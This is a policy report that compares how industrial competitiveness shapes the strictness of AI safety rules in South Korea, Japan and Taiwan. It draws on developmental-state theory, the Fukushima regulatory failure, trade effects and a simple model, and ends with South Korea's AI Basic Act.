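# Industrial Competitiveness and the Strictness of AI Safety Rules in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan

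## What a developmental state is, and how to tell a strict safety rule from a weak one

South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all promised light rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but by early 2026 their laws were quite different. South Korea's law was binding, Taiwan's was a set of principles, and Japan's mainly promoted the technology. On 27 November 2026, a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to Japan's law, according to the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

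South Korea, Japan and Taiwan each grew rich in the twentieth century under a government that steered industry, and each now wants to be Asia's leading centre for AI. South Korea has announced a US$576 billion plan for chips and AI, Japan has gathered its large technology firms behind a state-backed AI company, and Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, speaks of an "AI island". An opinion article in Taiwan News lists these plans and argues that the race itself keeps safety rules weak, because each government has a rational motive to limit its own safeguards while its neighbours may be doing the same. The argument is plausible, but it does not obviously account for South Korea's binding duties or Japan's change of course. Testing it requires a clear idea of what kind of states these are, and a measure of strictness that does not depend on what a government calls its law.

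### The developmental state

A developmental state is one whose government makes industrial growth its top priority and steers firms towards it through a capable bureaucracy. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, based the idea on the history of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) and contrasted it with the American "regulatory state". A regulatory state sets the rules for competition and lets the market decide which industries develop. Japan's government had its own view of which industries the country should have, and MITI led industrial policy as the "pilot agency".

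The Japanese state got much of its power over industry from its influence on credit. In 1972 Japanese companies owned only about 16 per cent of the capital they used, against 52 per cent in the United States. Large firms borrowed the rest from the big city banks. Those banks had lent so heavily that they depended on guarantees from the Bank of Japan, which was in practice an arm of the Ministry of Finance. Officials who wanted more steel or petrochemicals could therefore do a lot without a new law. Johnson wrote that the government's involvement in its chosen industries was "much greater than a formal or legal comparison" with other market economies would indicate. Comparing AI laws by their text alone could likewise miss much of a government's influence.

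In South Korea the best-known instrument was the export target. Amsden (1989), in *Asia's Next Giant*, observed that governments in Turkey and India had also subsidised industry, but mostly as giveaways, whereas the Korean government required something in return. The big business groups could take long-term loans at interest rates below inflation and sell in a protected home market. In exchange, they had to put the money into production instead of speculation, and they had to export. The government set export targets for individual firms. Because export sales are hard to fake, officials could also use them to see which firms had learned to make things well. Amsden calls this arrangement discipline and holds that the state had more of it over big business in Korea, Japan and Taiwan than in other countries that industrialised late.

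Taiwan relied more on public research institutes. In *Governing the Market*, Robert Wade (1990) argued that Taiwan's government led firms into new industries as well as removing obstacles for them. The standard example is the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which the government founded in 1973. The institute brought in foreign chip technology, trained engineers to use it, and then transferred both the technology and the engineers to new companies.

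Close ties of this kind between officials and firms often lead to favouritism. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared the computer industries of Korea, Brazil and India to find out why such ties sometimes do not. His answer was embedded autonomy, in which officials know their industries through constant contact with firms, but their careers depend on a merit-based civil service and not on those firms.

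Many economists never accepted this account of growth. In *Developmental States*, Haggard (2018) calls the literature heterodox in both economics and political science. Johnson quotes the sceptic Hugh Patrick, who credited Japan's growth mainly to private firms responding to fairly free markets. Patrick also conceded that added labour and capital, and their better use, left more than 40 per cent of output growth unexplained. Johnson tried to show that industrial policy explained part of the remainder, but the existence of unexplained growth doesn't by itself prove that ministries contributed to it. How much government steering contributed is still disputed. There is much less dispute that these governments did steer industry, which is what matters for studying safety rules.

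None of the definitions mentions safety. A government that puts industry first might see a safety rule as a cost to its firms or as a way to help them sell their products.

### Does the label still fit?

South Korea and Taiwan have become democracies since their boom years. South Koreans won direct presidential elections in 1987. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and first elected its president directly in 1996. Ministries that had answered to generals or a single ruling party now had to take account of voters, courts and an opposition. Japan was a democracy throughout its boom, although Johnson notes that its parliament amended the government's budget only once between 1955 and the early 1980s.

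Liberalisation took away some of the state's old tools. During the financial crisis of 1997–98, the International Monetary Fund lent South Korea money on condition that it free its financial markets. World Trade Organization rules limited the subsidies governments could give to existing industries. In 2001 Japan merged MITI into a new Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Meanwhile the largest firms had spread their factories and suppliers across the world, and a company that can raise money and build plants abroad depends less on a ministry's goodwill.

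In *Economic statecraft at the frontier*, Thurbon and Weiss (2021) dispute some scholars' conclusion that East Asia has entered a "post-developmental" age, in which the state writes rules for markets and lets business choose the industries. They identify a second argument behind that conclusion, which concerns knowledge more than power. While a country is catching up, its officials can aim for what richer countries make, but at the technological frontier they have nobody to copy. In the 1990s, Scott Callon made a similar argument about MITI and electronics, and Joseph Wong later made one about Korean biotechnology.

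Thurbon and Weiss chose robotics in South Korea as their test. In 2003 the government named intelligent robots as one of nine "growth engine" industries, when Korea had little of the technology and Japan had a lead of almost thirty years in humanoid robots. To get around that lead, officials picked service robots for homes and public offices, and planned to keep them cheap by supplying the computing over the country's fast broadband network. They then asked Samsung and the other chaebol, Korea's family-controlled conglomerates, to invest, but the chaebol held back.

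So the government worked with smaller firms. It funded consortia of companies and public research institutes, tested their prototypes in settings such as schools and post offices, and helped the firms find customers and finance. By 2006 the scheme had about 1,000 researchers and more than 30 companies. In 2008 parliament passed a Robot Act, which requires the government to publish a master plan for the industry every five years, so that a change of president would not end the programme. The chaebol came in after China began to promote its own robot makers in 2011. By 2015 ten chaebol had joined a state scheme to automate factories.

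Thurbon and Weiss call this relationship governed interdependence, in which the state keeps control of the goals and the rules for taking part, and works out the rest with firms. They prefer this idea to embedded autonomy, which they see as temporary because a successful state creates firms strong enough to do without the state. They argue that foreign competition keeps sending those firms back to the government for help. In *Developmental Mindset* (2016), Thurbon had already found a similar revival in finance, where lending by state-owned development banks returned after the crisis that was expected to end it.

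The robotics case is better evidence that the South Korean government was persistent than that it had power over companies. It supported robotics through four presidencies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state was retreating. But it could not make Samsung invest in 2003, and the conglomerates acted when China did. Thurbon and Weiss acknowledge that many of the automated factories reached only a basic level, and that some experts in Korea expected far more after fifteen years of support. One could just as well call South Korea a rich capitalist country with an unusually active government as a developmental state.

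In *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*, Buzna (2026) argues that the developmental state has returned in AI. Buzna treats "sovereign AI", meaning AI models and computing capacity under a country's own control, as the present-day equivalent of the earlier drives into steel, petrochemicals and semiconductors. The paper cites close coordination between state and industry, investment in skills, and a steady move towards higher-value work. Those features are real, but many governments outside East Asia could claim them today, so they do little to distinguish a developmental state. Two narrower traits are more useful for judging safety rules: a lead ministry whose main task is the growth of the industry, and something that firms want from that ministry, such as loans, contracts or computing time. Both still exist, though in weaker form than in 1970, and they probably vary more between industries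 than a single label for the whole state suggests.

### Competitiveness framing

Competitiveness framing means presenting a policy question mainly as a matter of how the nation's industry compares with its rivals. Korea's robot programme grew out of this kind of framing. In the early 2000s politicians, business leaders and journalists spoke of a "sandwich effect", with Korean manufacturing squeezed between a cheaper China that was catching up and a Japan that was still ahead. A 2001 *Korea Times* editorial, quoted by Thurbon and Weiss, warned that Korea was "vanishing, sandwiched between two economic juggernauts". Chin Daeje, the president of Samsung Electronics, also spoke publicly about the threat. Roh Moo-hyun telephoned him two days after becoming president of Korea in February 2003 and offered him a ministry.

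Industrial policy, by contrast, is what a government does for an industry through loans, grants, purchases and research. A state can subsidise an industry for decades without anyone arguing that safety rules hurt it. Thurbon and Weiss point out that governments often support industries to protect jobs, help a poor region or win votes, with no foreign rival in mind. A minister can also oppose a safety rule in the name of national competitiveness without spending any money. Even when competitiveness arguments accompany subsidies, they may not concern safety. In Thurbon and Weiss's account of robotics, people cited the sandwich effect to justify budgets, public purchasing and a promotion law, but nobody cited it against a safety rule.

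Buzna's essay applies the framing to a rule. South Korea fell in a 2025 ranking of digital competitiveness, and Buzna partly blames the country's Personal Information Protection Act, calling it highly risk-averse and a source of compliance costs. The act protects people's data, but Buzna judges it by its effect on a national ranking. The explanation is weak because the act has been in force since 2011, with amendments, and the fall came in one year.

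All three governments spend heavily on AI. If that spending counted as competitiveness framing, all three would have it, and comparing them would reveal nothing about how the framing affects safety rules. Evidence of the framing therefore has to come from speeches, strategies and the stated purposes of laws, and evidence of industrial policy from budgets.

### How strict is a rule?

In this report, an AI safety rule is any official measure meant to prevent or limit harm from AI. The harm may come from systems in everyday use, such as a driverless car that hits a pedestrian or a hospital program that misses a tumour. It may also come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which might help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, or might escape their operators' control. The definition covers official guidelines as well as statutes, because Japan relies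 heavily on guidelines to govern industry.

A rule's stringency is how strict it is as written and in practice. Six dimensions cover most of it, and each can be scored from 0 to 2.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice or principles | A duty only to make an effort, or one with wide exceptions | A binding duty |
| Scope | Misses most of the firms or systems that could cause the harm | Covers a good part of them | Covers nearly all, including foreign providers |
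| Timing | Applies only once harm has occurred, or has no start date | Applies after release, or penalties are on hold | In full effect, and applies before release |
| Sanctions | None | An indirect penalty, or a fine too small to matter | A serious penalty for the unsafe conduct itself |
| Independence of the enforcer | The body that promotes the industry | A separate office under the same minister | A body with no task of promotion |
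| Actual enforcement | No checks | Occasional checks or informal requests | Regular checks, with consequences for firms that fail |

Administrative guidance is official advice without legal force that firms usually follow because they depend on the ministry. It scores 0 for legal force even when firms obey it, and their obedience is counted under actual enforcement. A grace period is a time after a law takes effect when the government withholds penalties, and it lowers the score for timing. An indirect penalty punishes a firm for refusing an official request for a report or ignoring an order, so a firm that complies with every request and order can still run a dangerous system without being penalized.

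Independence suffers most under a dual mandate, where one body must both promote an industry and police its safety, because an official who delays a product for safety reasons also misses a growth target. Korean robotics came close to this. Under the Robot Act, the government set up the Korea Institute for Robot Industry Advancement to promote the industry, and the institute also oversees the regulatory framework for the industry's development.

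To see how the scoring works, suppose a law covers AI systems that read medical scans. Any company, domestic or foreign, that sells one to a hospital must test how often the system misses a disease and send the results to the ministry of industry within 60 days of the first sale. The law doesn't cover sales to private clinics, which buy about half of these systems. The ministry can order a company to hand over missing results and fine it for ignoring the order, but the law sets no penalty for selling a system that did badly in the tests. In two years, the ministry writes to eleven companies and fines none.

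Legal force scores 2 because the duty is binding. Scope scores 1 because of the clinics, and timing scores 1 because patients meet the system before the ministry sees any results. Sanctions score 1 because the only fine is an indirect penalty. Independence scores 0 because the ministry of industry also promotes the makers of these systems. Enforcement scores 1 for the eleven letters. The law's total is 6 out of 12, even though a minister could truthfully describe it as mandatory testing with fines.

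Now suppose the same ministry had issued only guidance, advising every maker, foreign or domestic, to test before the first sale. The ministry checks each maker once a year and excludes those that skip the tests from its loan programme. Legal force, formal sanctions and independence all score 0, while scope, timing and enforcement score 2 each. The total is again 6, but patients are probably safer under the guidance, at least while the makers want the loans. The six separate scores are therefore more informative than their sum. Adding them also treats every dimension as equally important, without much justification. A law that took effect last month has no enforcement record, so its enforcement score should be left blank rather than entered as 0.

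## Theory: when a state that puts industry first writes weak safety rules, and when strict ones

The simplest theory of weak safety rules is the race to the bottom. Companies can move, so governments that want their investment lower the cost of doing business, which puts pressure on neighbouring governments to do the same. Scholars also call this the Delaware effect, after the American state whose company law suits managers so well that other states relaxed theirs to compete. The Taiwan News article about Asia's AI race applies similar reasoning to South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

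Research on pollution rules mostly contradicts the theory. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reviewed that research and found no evidence that countries or American states with strict rules had more trouble attracting investment. Meeting the rules usually cost firms too little to justify a move. Air quality in large cities in China, Brazil and Mexico improved even as capital became more mobile. The review also notes that a government may avoid a stricter rule that its citizens want because it fears, even mistakenly, for its industry. The evidence can't rule out this subtler effect, because nobody can observe the rule the government would otherwise have written.

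If companies seldom move to escape strict rules, weak rules in a developmental state probably have more to do with how its ministries work than with fear that companies will leave.

### How rules weaken inside the government

Suppose a ministry is responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety, and one of its safety inspectors wants to hold back a new product for six months of tests. A colleague on the promotion side can put a figure on the lost sales, while the inspector can only describe an accident that may never happen. The minister settles the dispute in private, and parliament never learns that anyone disagreed. If the inspector worked for a separate body, the promoters would have to argue their case to that body or to the cabinet, and more people would hear about the risk.

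Officials also depend on firms for information, especially about new technology. To write a safety standard, a ministry needs to know what can go wrong and what it would cost to prevent. The firms know most about both, and they gain if officials overestimate the cost or underestimate the danger. Their estimates reach the ministry through the same close contact that Peter Evans considered a strength of these bureaucracies. A ministry without its own engineers cannot easily check those estimates.

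Deadlines for catching up with richer competitors can give governments a reason to delay safety testing. Woo-Cumings (2006), in *The Rule of Law, Legal Traditions, and Economic Growth in East Asia*, argues that the countries that industrialised first could let judges build up the law case by case, while latecomers such as Germany and Japan used the state to industrialise faster because richer competitors already existed. Woo-Cumings is writing about law and growth, but the argument can be extended to safety. A government that has announced the year a product will go on sale can't skip the engineering, but it can postpone some of the testing until after the launch.

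Ministries also use administrative guidance in place of law. Nakagawa (1998), in *Administrative Guidance*, explains that a Japanese agency may use it for any purpose within its general duties, including aims that parliament never voted on. An agency can also use it to avoid formal proceedings. If a firm seems to have broken a rule, officials may advise it to fix the problem and issue no corrective order if it complies. This saves time and may remove the danger sooner, but without a formal order, other firms and the people at risk may never find out what went wrong.

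Guidance also depends on the firm's consent. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 1993 that when an agency uses guidance to pursue standards of its own, compliance must be entirely voluntary. According to a review of his work, *Authority with Power*, the legal scholar John Haley holds that the Japanese state has weak legal sanctions and so relies on informal means, which shifts effective control to those who can manipulate them. Companies seem to have been fairly content with administrative guidance. In an October 1996 newspaper poll cited in the political scientist Steven Vogel's *Can Japan Disengage?* (1997), 82 per cent of Japanese firms wanted changes to regulation, but only 35 per cent wanted changes to guidance.

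### Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011

Japan's nuclear industry had all of these problems except the race to market. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactor cores overheated, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade".

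The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power.

The commission traced in detail what happened to one safety rule. Engineers had designed the oldest part of the plant in the 1960s to withstand ground acceleration of 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. In 2006 a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and NISA told the power companies to check their plants against them. TEPCO's interim report on one reactor, in March 2008, assumed 600 gal. It covered the reactor building and only seven of the many other important safety installations, and NISA accepted it. The final reports were due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided on its own to postpone them to January 2016. It already knew that the plant needed a lot of reinforcement.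 When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not reinforced the three oldest reactors, and NISA had not ordered it to.

Nobody knows whether that reinforcement would have changed the outcome. TEPCO blamed the tsunami alone, while the commission thought the earthquake might also have damaged safety equipment that no one could yet inspect. The tsunami's role is less in doubt. Both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA wrote no rule about it and TEPCO built no protection against it.

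NISA relied heavily on the industry's estimates. It estimated how high a tsunami might be with a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The power companies had been improperly involved in choosing that method, and NISA did not check that it was valid. NISA also told the companies that they did not need to plan for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the report explaining why.

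Preparation for severe accidents was voluntary. In 1991 a panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission had left the details to the power companies, reasoning that they had the technical competence. The companies' emergency equipment ended up less robust than the equipment they used every day. When the regulators began to favour binding rules in 2010, the companies lobbied through their trade association to slow the rules' introduction.

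One of their motives was fear of lawsuits. The companies and the regulators had told the public for years that nuclear power was safe. A new safety requirement would have implied that the existing reactors fell short, which would have helped anyone suing to close them. Similarly, when the Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its emergency guidelines in 2006, it feared that better emergency planning would alarm residents who had heard so many assurances of safety.

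The Fukushima findings are good evidence that a dual mandate can be dangerous, but they don't isolate its effect. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was under the Cabinet Office rather than METI, also went along with the delays. The National Diet of Japan's commission attributed the industry's capture of the regulators partly to the regulators' lack of expertise, which moving them to another ministry would not have fixed. Its chairman put much of the blame on Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority, but the commission's formal conclusions trace the root causes to organisations and regulation, which is more useful because a government can change those. An inquiry that begins with a disaster also can't show how often a dual mandate does no harm.

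Japan expanded nuclear power after the oil shocks of the 1970s mainly to make its energy supply more secure, not to compete for exports, and TEPCO sold its electricity at home. Fukushima therefore shows how a favoured industry can weaken its regulator, but it does not show that talk of foreign competition played a part.

### Export markets that demand safety

Foreign trade can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after a state known for strict standards. When a big, rich market adopts a strict rule for a product, foreign firms have to meet it to sell there. Once they have paid to redesign the product, they would rather make one version than two, so they start to favour the same rule at home. That rule would also put local competitors that haven't redesigned their products at a disadvantage. The exporters may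 then be on the same side as consumer or environmental groups.

The car industry fits this pattern. The United States adopted emission standards for cars in 1970, and Japan and European countries soon did the same. The environmental scientist Eri Saikawa counted 65 countries, 34 of them developing, that had chosen to regulate car emissions by the early 2010s, as reported in Reason's *Regulatory Races*. Countries may copy a rule for many reasons, so the count alone doesn't prove that trade was responsible. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, a large cross-country study, comes closer by looking at where developing countries exported their cars and parts. It found evidence consistent with exports to stricter markets raising standards.

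Vogel and Kagan argue that the effect is more likely when the rule concerns the product itself, the stricter market is large compared with the exporter's own, the cost of changing is low relative to the value of access, and the country's main export market has significantly stricter rules. Two European bans show how much cost matters. American regulators tightened their rules after Europe banned fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, a ban they could satisfy fairly cheaply. But adapting to Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones would have been expensive, and the United States gave up an important market instead.

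Who buys a country's exports also affects how strict its rules are. Canada adopted stricter car emission standards largely because its biggest customer, the United States, had them. According to a study that Vogel and Kagan review, the pressure would be quite different if Canada sent 80 per cent of its exports to Mexico. So exporting a lot is not enough to make a country adopt strict rules. A Korean or Taiwanese firm whose foreign customers care only about price has no reason to ask for stricter rules at home.

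Trading up also does little to protect people who never use the product. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive pollution controls. A foreign buyer can refuse a car with bad brakes, but a faultless component may come from a factory that harms its workers. Some of the European Union's common rules reflect this difference. The EU often raised product standards close to those of its stricter members, but for production processes it often settled for what most members already did.

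### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter went further and argued that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive, even without a demanding foreign customer. Economists objected that firms would already have made any profitable improvement. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) collects several replies. Managers may put off investments that cost money now and pay back later. Buyers may be unable to tell a good product from a bad one, so they buy the cheaper one until a standard or label shows which is better. The second reply applies to safety at least as well as to pollution, because customers can rarely check how safe a product is before buying it.

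Researchers have tested the parts of the hypothesis separately. The modest claim that regulation leads to innovation has good support. In one American study, a 1 per cent rise in pollution control costs was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers from around the world and also found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation.

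The claim that innovation more than repays the cost of regulation has weaker support. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries, which found that regulation led to innovation and innovation helped the business, but the direct cost of regulation was larger than the benefit. Studies that allow more time give Porter more support. In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains by the fourth year more than offset the loss. *Empirical Evidence on the Effects of Environmental Policy Stringency on Productivity Growth*, which covers the rich countries of the OECD, found a dip in productivity growth one year before a policy changed, but later gains offset it within three years.

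The OECD's *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Environmental Policies*, which used data from 17 countries, found that only the most productive firms gained from stricter rules. A leading exporter might therefore do well under a strict rule that hurts its small suppliers, and a ministry with yearly growth targets would see the losses before the gains. All of this evidence comes from environmental policy, where cutting waste can save a firm money on materials. A safety test doesn't automatically save money in this way, and it benefits the firm mainly if customers trust the product more afterwards.

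### State capacity, accidents and the public

The power that lets a ministry build an industry can also help it enforce a rule. After the financial crisis of 1997, the South Korean government used administrative guidance to make companies restructure and become more transparent. Woo-Cumings concludes that rapid reform works best in countries that already have a powerful, centralised government. Haley's account of informal control would suggest the opposite, but the two are compatible because guidance works when firms need the government badly, as Korean companies did then, and works less well when they can refuse without serious consequences. State capacity therefore makes a strict policy easier to carry out, but doesn't make ministers more likely to choose it.

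A government that gives up its old controls doesn't necessarily end up with fewer rules. Steven Vogel's *Freer Markets, More Rules* (1996) compares Britain and Japan during the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s, especially in telecommunications and finance. Both countries opened their markets and added rules at the same time, each in its own way, and in both the government led the process more than business did. This makes sense for an industry such as telephones, where a ministry can give private instructions to a monopoly but competing companies need written rules on how to share a network. Such rules manage competition, so having more of them doesn't mean the public is safer.

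New rules may also help domestic firms. In *International Games With National Rules* (1997), Steven Vogel asked whether national regulators compete through laxity or through "regulatory subsidy", rigging the rules in favour of their own firms. Vogel found no single trend in either direction in British and Japanese telecommunications and finance. A government can help its firms with either loose or strict rules, depending on what those firms are good at.

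An accident can quickly shift the balance toward strict rules. It replaces an estimate of harm with actual victims. It also threatens sales and public consent, so the industry's promoters may start to want a strict rule to restore confidence. Japan passed a law on nuclear emergencies after a 1999 accident at a uranium plant in Tokaimura. After Fukushima, it abolished NISA and, in September 2012, opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside METI.

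However, rules written after an accident tend to fit that accident. Japan organised its emergency medical care for radiation around the problems of the 1999 accident, and most of the designated facilities were useless at Fukushima. Some were too close to the plant, and others had too little space or too few trained staff. The National Diet of Japan's commission also found that covering up small accidents had become accepted practice in the industry. Accidents that stay hidden create no pressure for change, and neither do diseases that appear twenty years after exposure.

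Courts and civic groups can bring such harms to light. They did relatively little of this during Japan's boom. Woo-Cumings notes that people then seldom sued to defend their rights and that the courts gave consumers minimal protection. The Japanese brought over a third fewer civil cases per person in 1950–90 than in 1892–1940. Democratisation gave critics of industry in South Korea and Taiwan more ways to act. South Korea set up a constitutional court in 1988. In Taiwan, large protests after the Fukushima disaster helped persuade the government to halt construction of a fourth nuclear plant in 2014.

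Civic groups do not always oppose producers, though. Steven Vogel found that Japanese consumer groups campaigned against cheaper food imports in the 1980s out of loyalty to farmers. They generally preferred more regulation to less, but some of the regulation they defended protected domestic businesses from competition. The threat of lawsuits can also lead firms to resist safety rules, as TEPCO's behaviour shows. It probably makes firms more willing to accept a standard that protects them from blame if they meet it, but it gives them a reason to fight a new standard that amounts to an admission that thousands of existing products are unsafe.

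### A simple model

A small model helps to show how these forces combine. Suppose a government chooses how strict to make a rule. Call its choice s, where 0 means no rule and 1 means the strictest practical rule. It wants to make the following sum as large as possible:

w(e − c)s − (1 − w)h(1 − s)²

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government puts on competitiveness, and 1 − w is the weight it puts on safety. Complying with the strictest rule costs industry c, and the resulting trust abroad brings in e. With no rule at all, the public would suffer harm h. Because of the square, the first steps towards a strict rule prevent the most harm. Moving from s = 0 to s = 0.5 removes three-quarters of the harm.

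The government should keep tightening the rule until a little more strictness would cost as much as it gains. At that point the slope of the sum is zero:

w(e − c) + 2(1 − w)h(1 − s) = 0

Solving for s gives the best choice whenever c is greater than e:

s = 1 − w(c − e) / (2(1 − w)h)

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is 0. If e is at least as large as c, the strictest rule costs industry nothing on balance, so the best choice is 1. The table uses invented numbers.

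| Situation | w | c | e | h | Best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on competitiveness and safety | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| More weight on competitiveness | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The same, but foreign buyers reward safety | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 |
| The same as the second row, but twice the harm | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.625 |

Raising the weight on competitiveness from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the strictness of the rule, and at two-thirds the rule disappears. The government in the third row puts the same weight on competitiveness as the one in the second, but it chooses a stricter rule than the one in the first because safety now helps sell the product. In this model, a focus on competitiveness weakens a rule only if compliance costs industry more than it brings in.

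The formula also shows why officials' sources of information matter. Suppose that, in the first row, firms persuade the government that the harm is 0.5 when it is really 1. The best choice then appears to fall from 0.50 to 0, although the government cares about safety as much as before. If an accident corrected the estimate, the government would restore the rule without any change in its values.

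The model reduces strictness to one number, so it can't represent a government that passes a demanding law and then doesn't enforce it. It treats industry as a single firm, although exporters may gain while small suppliers bear the cost. Its values stay fixed, whereas Porter expected costs to fall as firms learned. It also omits rival governments and courts. Since nobody can measure w directly, almost any law could be explained afterwards by choosing a suitable value. The model can therefore indicate whether a rule should become stricter or weaker when something else changes, but its exact figures aren't meaningful.

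### Five predictions

The mechanisms lead to five predictions about safety rules in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

1. Domestic champions, the national firms that a government most wants to succeed, will face softer duties than foreign firms selling similar products. The difference may lie in an exemption, a later deadline or gentler enforcement. Equal duties with equal enforcement would count against the prediction, and so would a law that in practice falls mainly on domestic firms because the government can't reach foreign ones. Steven Vogel's mixed findings on regulatory subsidy are a reason not to be too confident about this one.

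2. When the public demands a safety rule that industry dislikes, the government will usually delay or narrow it instead of openly refusing. It might withhold penalties for a few years, or set a threshold that hardly any product reaches. The prediction fails if governments often reject such rules outright, or if they pass broad ones that take full effect at once.

3. Rules will tighten within about two years of an accident that the public can see, and mainly for the kind of harm it caused. Several widely reported accidents with no such response would be evidence against this. So would major tightening in quiet periods, unless a foreign market had begun to demand it.

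4. Within each country, rules will be stricter for products whose foreign buyers need to trust their safety than for equally dangerous products sold at home. They will also be stricter for the product than for conditions in the factory. If strictness follows the size of the danger whatever the buyers want, the prediction is wrong.

5. Governments will protect industrial secrets strictly while protecting the public weakly in the same industry. A leaked design helps a foreign rival directly, so a ministry that promotes industry has every reason to punish the leak. One can check this by comparing the penalties, and how often the authorities impose them, for leaking a firm's technology and for endangering its workers or customers. If the penalties for endangering people are as heavy and as common, the prediction fails. If it holds, the weak protection of the public can't be due to a general inability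 to enforce the law.

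## Official texts and public opinion: does talk of competitiveness change the rules?

Researchers cannot directly measure how much weight a government puts on competitiveness, so they look for evidence in what officials and lawmakers write. They can identify an argument in these texts and trace where it came from. Showing that the argument changed a rule is much harder, because a minister who had already decided on a light rule would defend it in the same words.

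### Studies of policy texts

*Defining risk in AI legislation* (2024) argues that South Korea's long reliance on information technology for economic growth led lawmakers to put competitiveness ahead of possible harm to society. The debate presented a binary choice between promoting AI to keep Korea's place in the world and regulating it to guard against the unpredictable effects of a new technology. The article recommends a slower discussion that considers a broader range of risks.

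*Traveling AI‐essentialism and national AI strategies* (Kim, 2023) compares the national AI strategies of South Korea and France. Both strategies presented the advance of AI as a fact of nature, which helped political and business leaders justify spending more on it. They shared much of their language, but their measures differed in line with how each country had thought about computing in the twentieth century. Korea had come to see technology as the means of national development, while France worried about an "American challenge".

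Talk of catching up is also common outside East Asia. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) graded African AI strategies on their tone, emphasis on development and the prominence of risk. Every strategy presented AI as a route to development. Nigeria linked AI to becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to be the continent's AI hub. But South Africa's strategy combined a strong emphasis on development with a cautious tone and moderate attention to risk, so ambition evidently doesn't determine how cautious a strategy will be.

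In the United States, talk of competitiveness is more about security than industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that treating leadership in AI as a matter of national security turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". A country can survive losing market share, so a government that fears only for its industry probably has more room to compromise over safety rules than one that fears for the country's survival.

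Official texts can also be weak without mentioning competitiveness much. South Korea's 2020 ethics guidelines included human dignity and the public good among their basic principles and set ten requirements, including safety and accountability. But they had no penalties or approval procedure, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). Their wording makes them look protective, but they score 0 for legal force.

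Korean lawmakers later disagreed a great deal about AI rules, although they all heard the same arguments about competitiveness. In December 2020 a start-up released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a twenty-year-old student. It made sexist remarks and disclosed personal data, and the privacy regulator fined the company in April 2021. That year members of parliament proposed two different AI bills. Nearly three-quarters of one bill's text concerned promoting AI, and it required developers only to "endeavor" to make AI trustworthy. The other set specific duties for high-risk systems. A combined bill in 2023 kept the high-risk category but also the principle of permitting AI first and regulating it later, and both industry and civic groups attacked the bill. The push for stricter bills followed the Lee Luda scandal, as the theory of accidents would predict, while the talk of competitiveness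 was present throughout.

### Top three, AI-friendly, AI island

South Korea was aiming for third place in global digital competitiveness well before it had an AI law. Its 2019 AI strategy set that target for 2030, along with an economic gain of 455 trillion won, according to the OECD policy database entry *National Strategy for AI* (2025). The newer goal, reported in Digital Watch's *South Korea sets ambition to become AI leader*, is to be one of the top three AI powers by 2028. Between the two announcements, the country moved from voluntary guidelines alone to a binding law. The ambition hardly changed in that time, so it can't by itself explain the new law.

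The government also renamed the National AI Committee, which oversees AI policy, the National AI Strategy Committee. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* places it under the president's office. Parliament wrote the reorganisation into law through an amendment in December 2025. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*, reports that the amendment also increased support for AI innovation and for vulnerable groups, and provided for the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

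In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min quotes the science ministry as writing that it wanted the law's grace period to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Officials rarely say so plainly that they mean to hold a rule back. The statement is better evidence that the government had moved its focus from oversight to growth than the new name, which Min takes as proof of the shift but which is weak evidence.

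Others thought the same law went too far. *From Fast Follower to Innovation Leader*, by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, describes a law that began as industrial promotion and was turning into heavy regulation. ITIF blames a wider Korean system in which companies may do only what the law expressly permits and officials add informal restrictions. For example, financial regulators "guided" banks not to open cryptocurrency trading accounts for companies, although the relevant law did not forbid it. Administrative guidance can thus make rules stricter or softer than the written law. ITIF thinks the Korean system worked while the country was copying established industries but now lets China get ahead.

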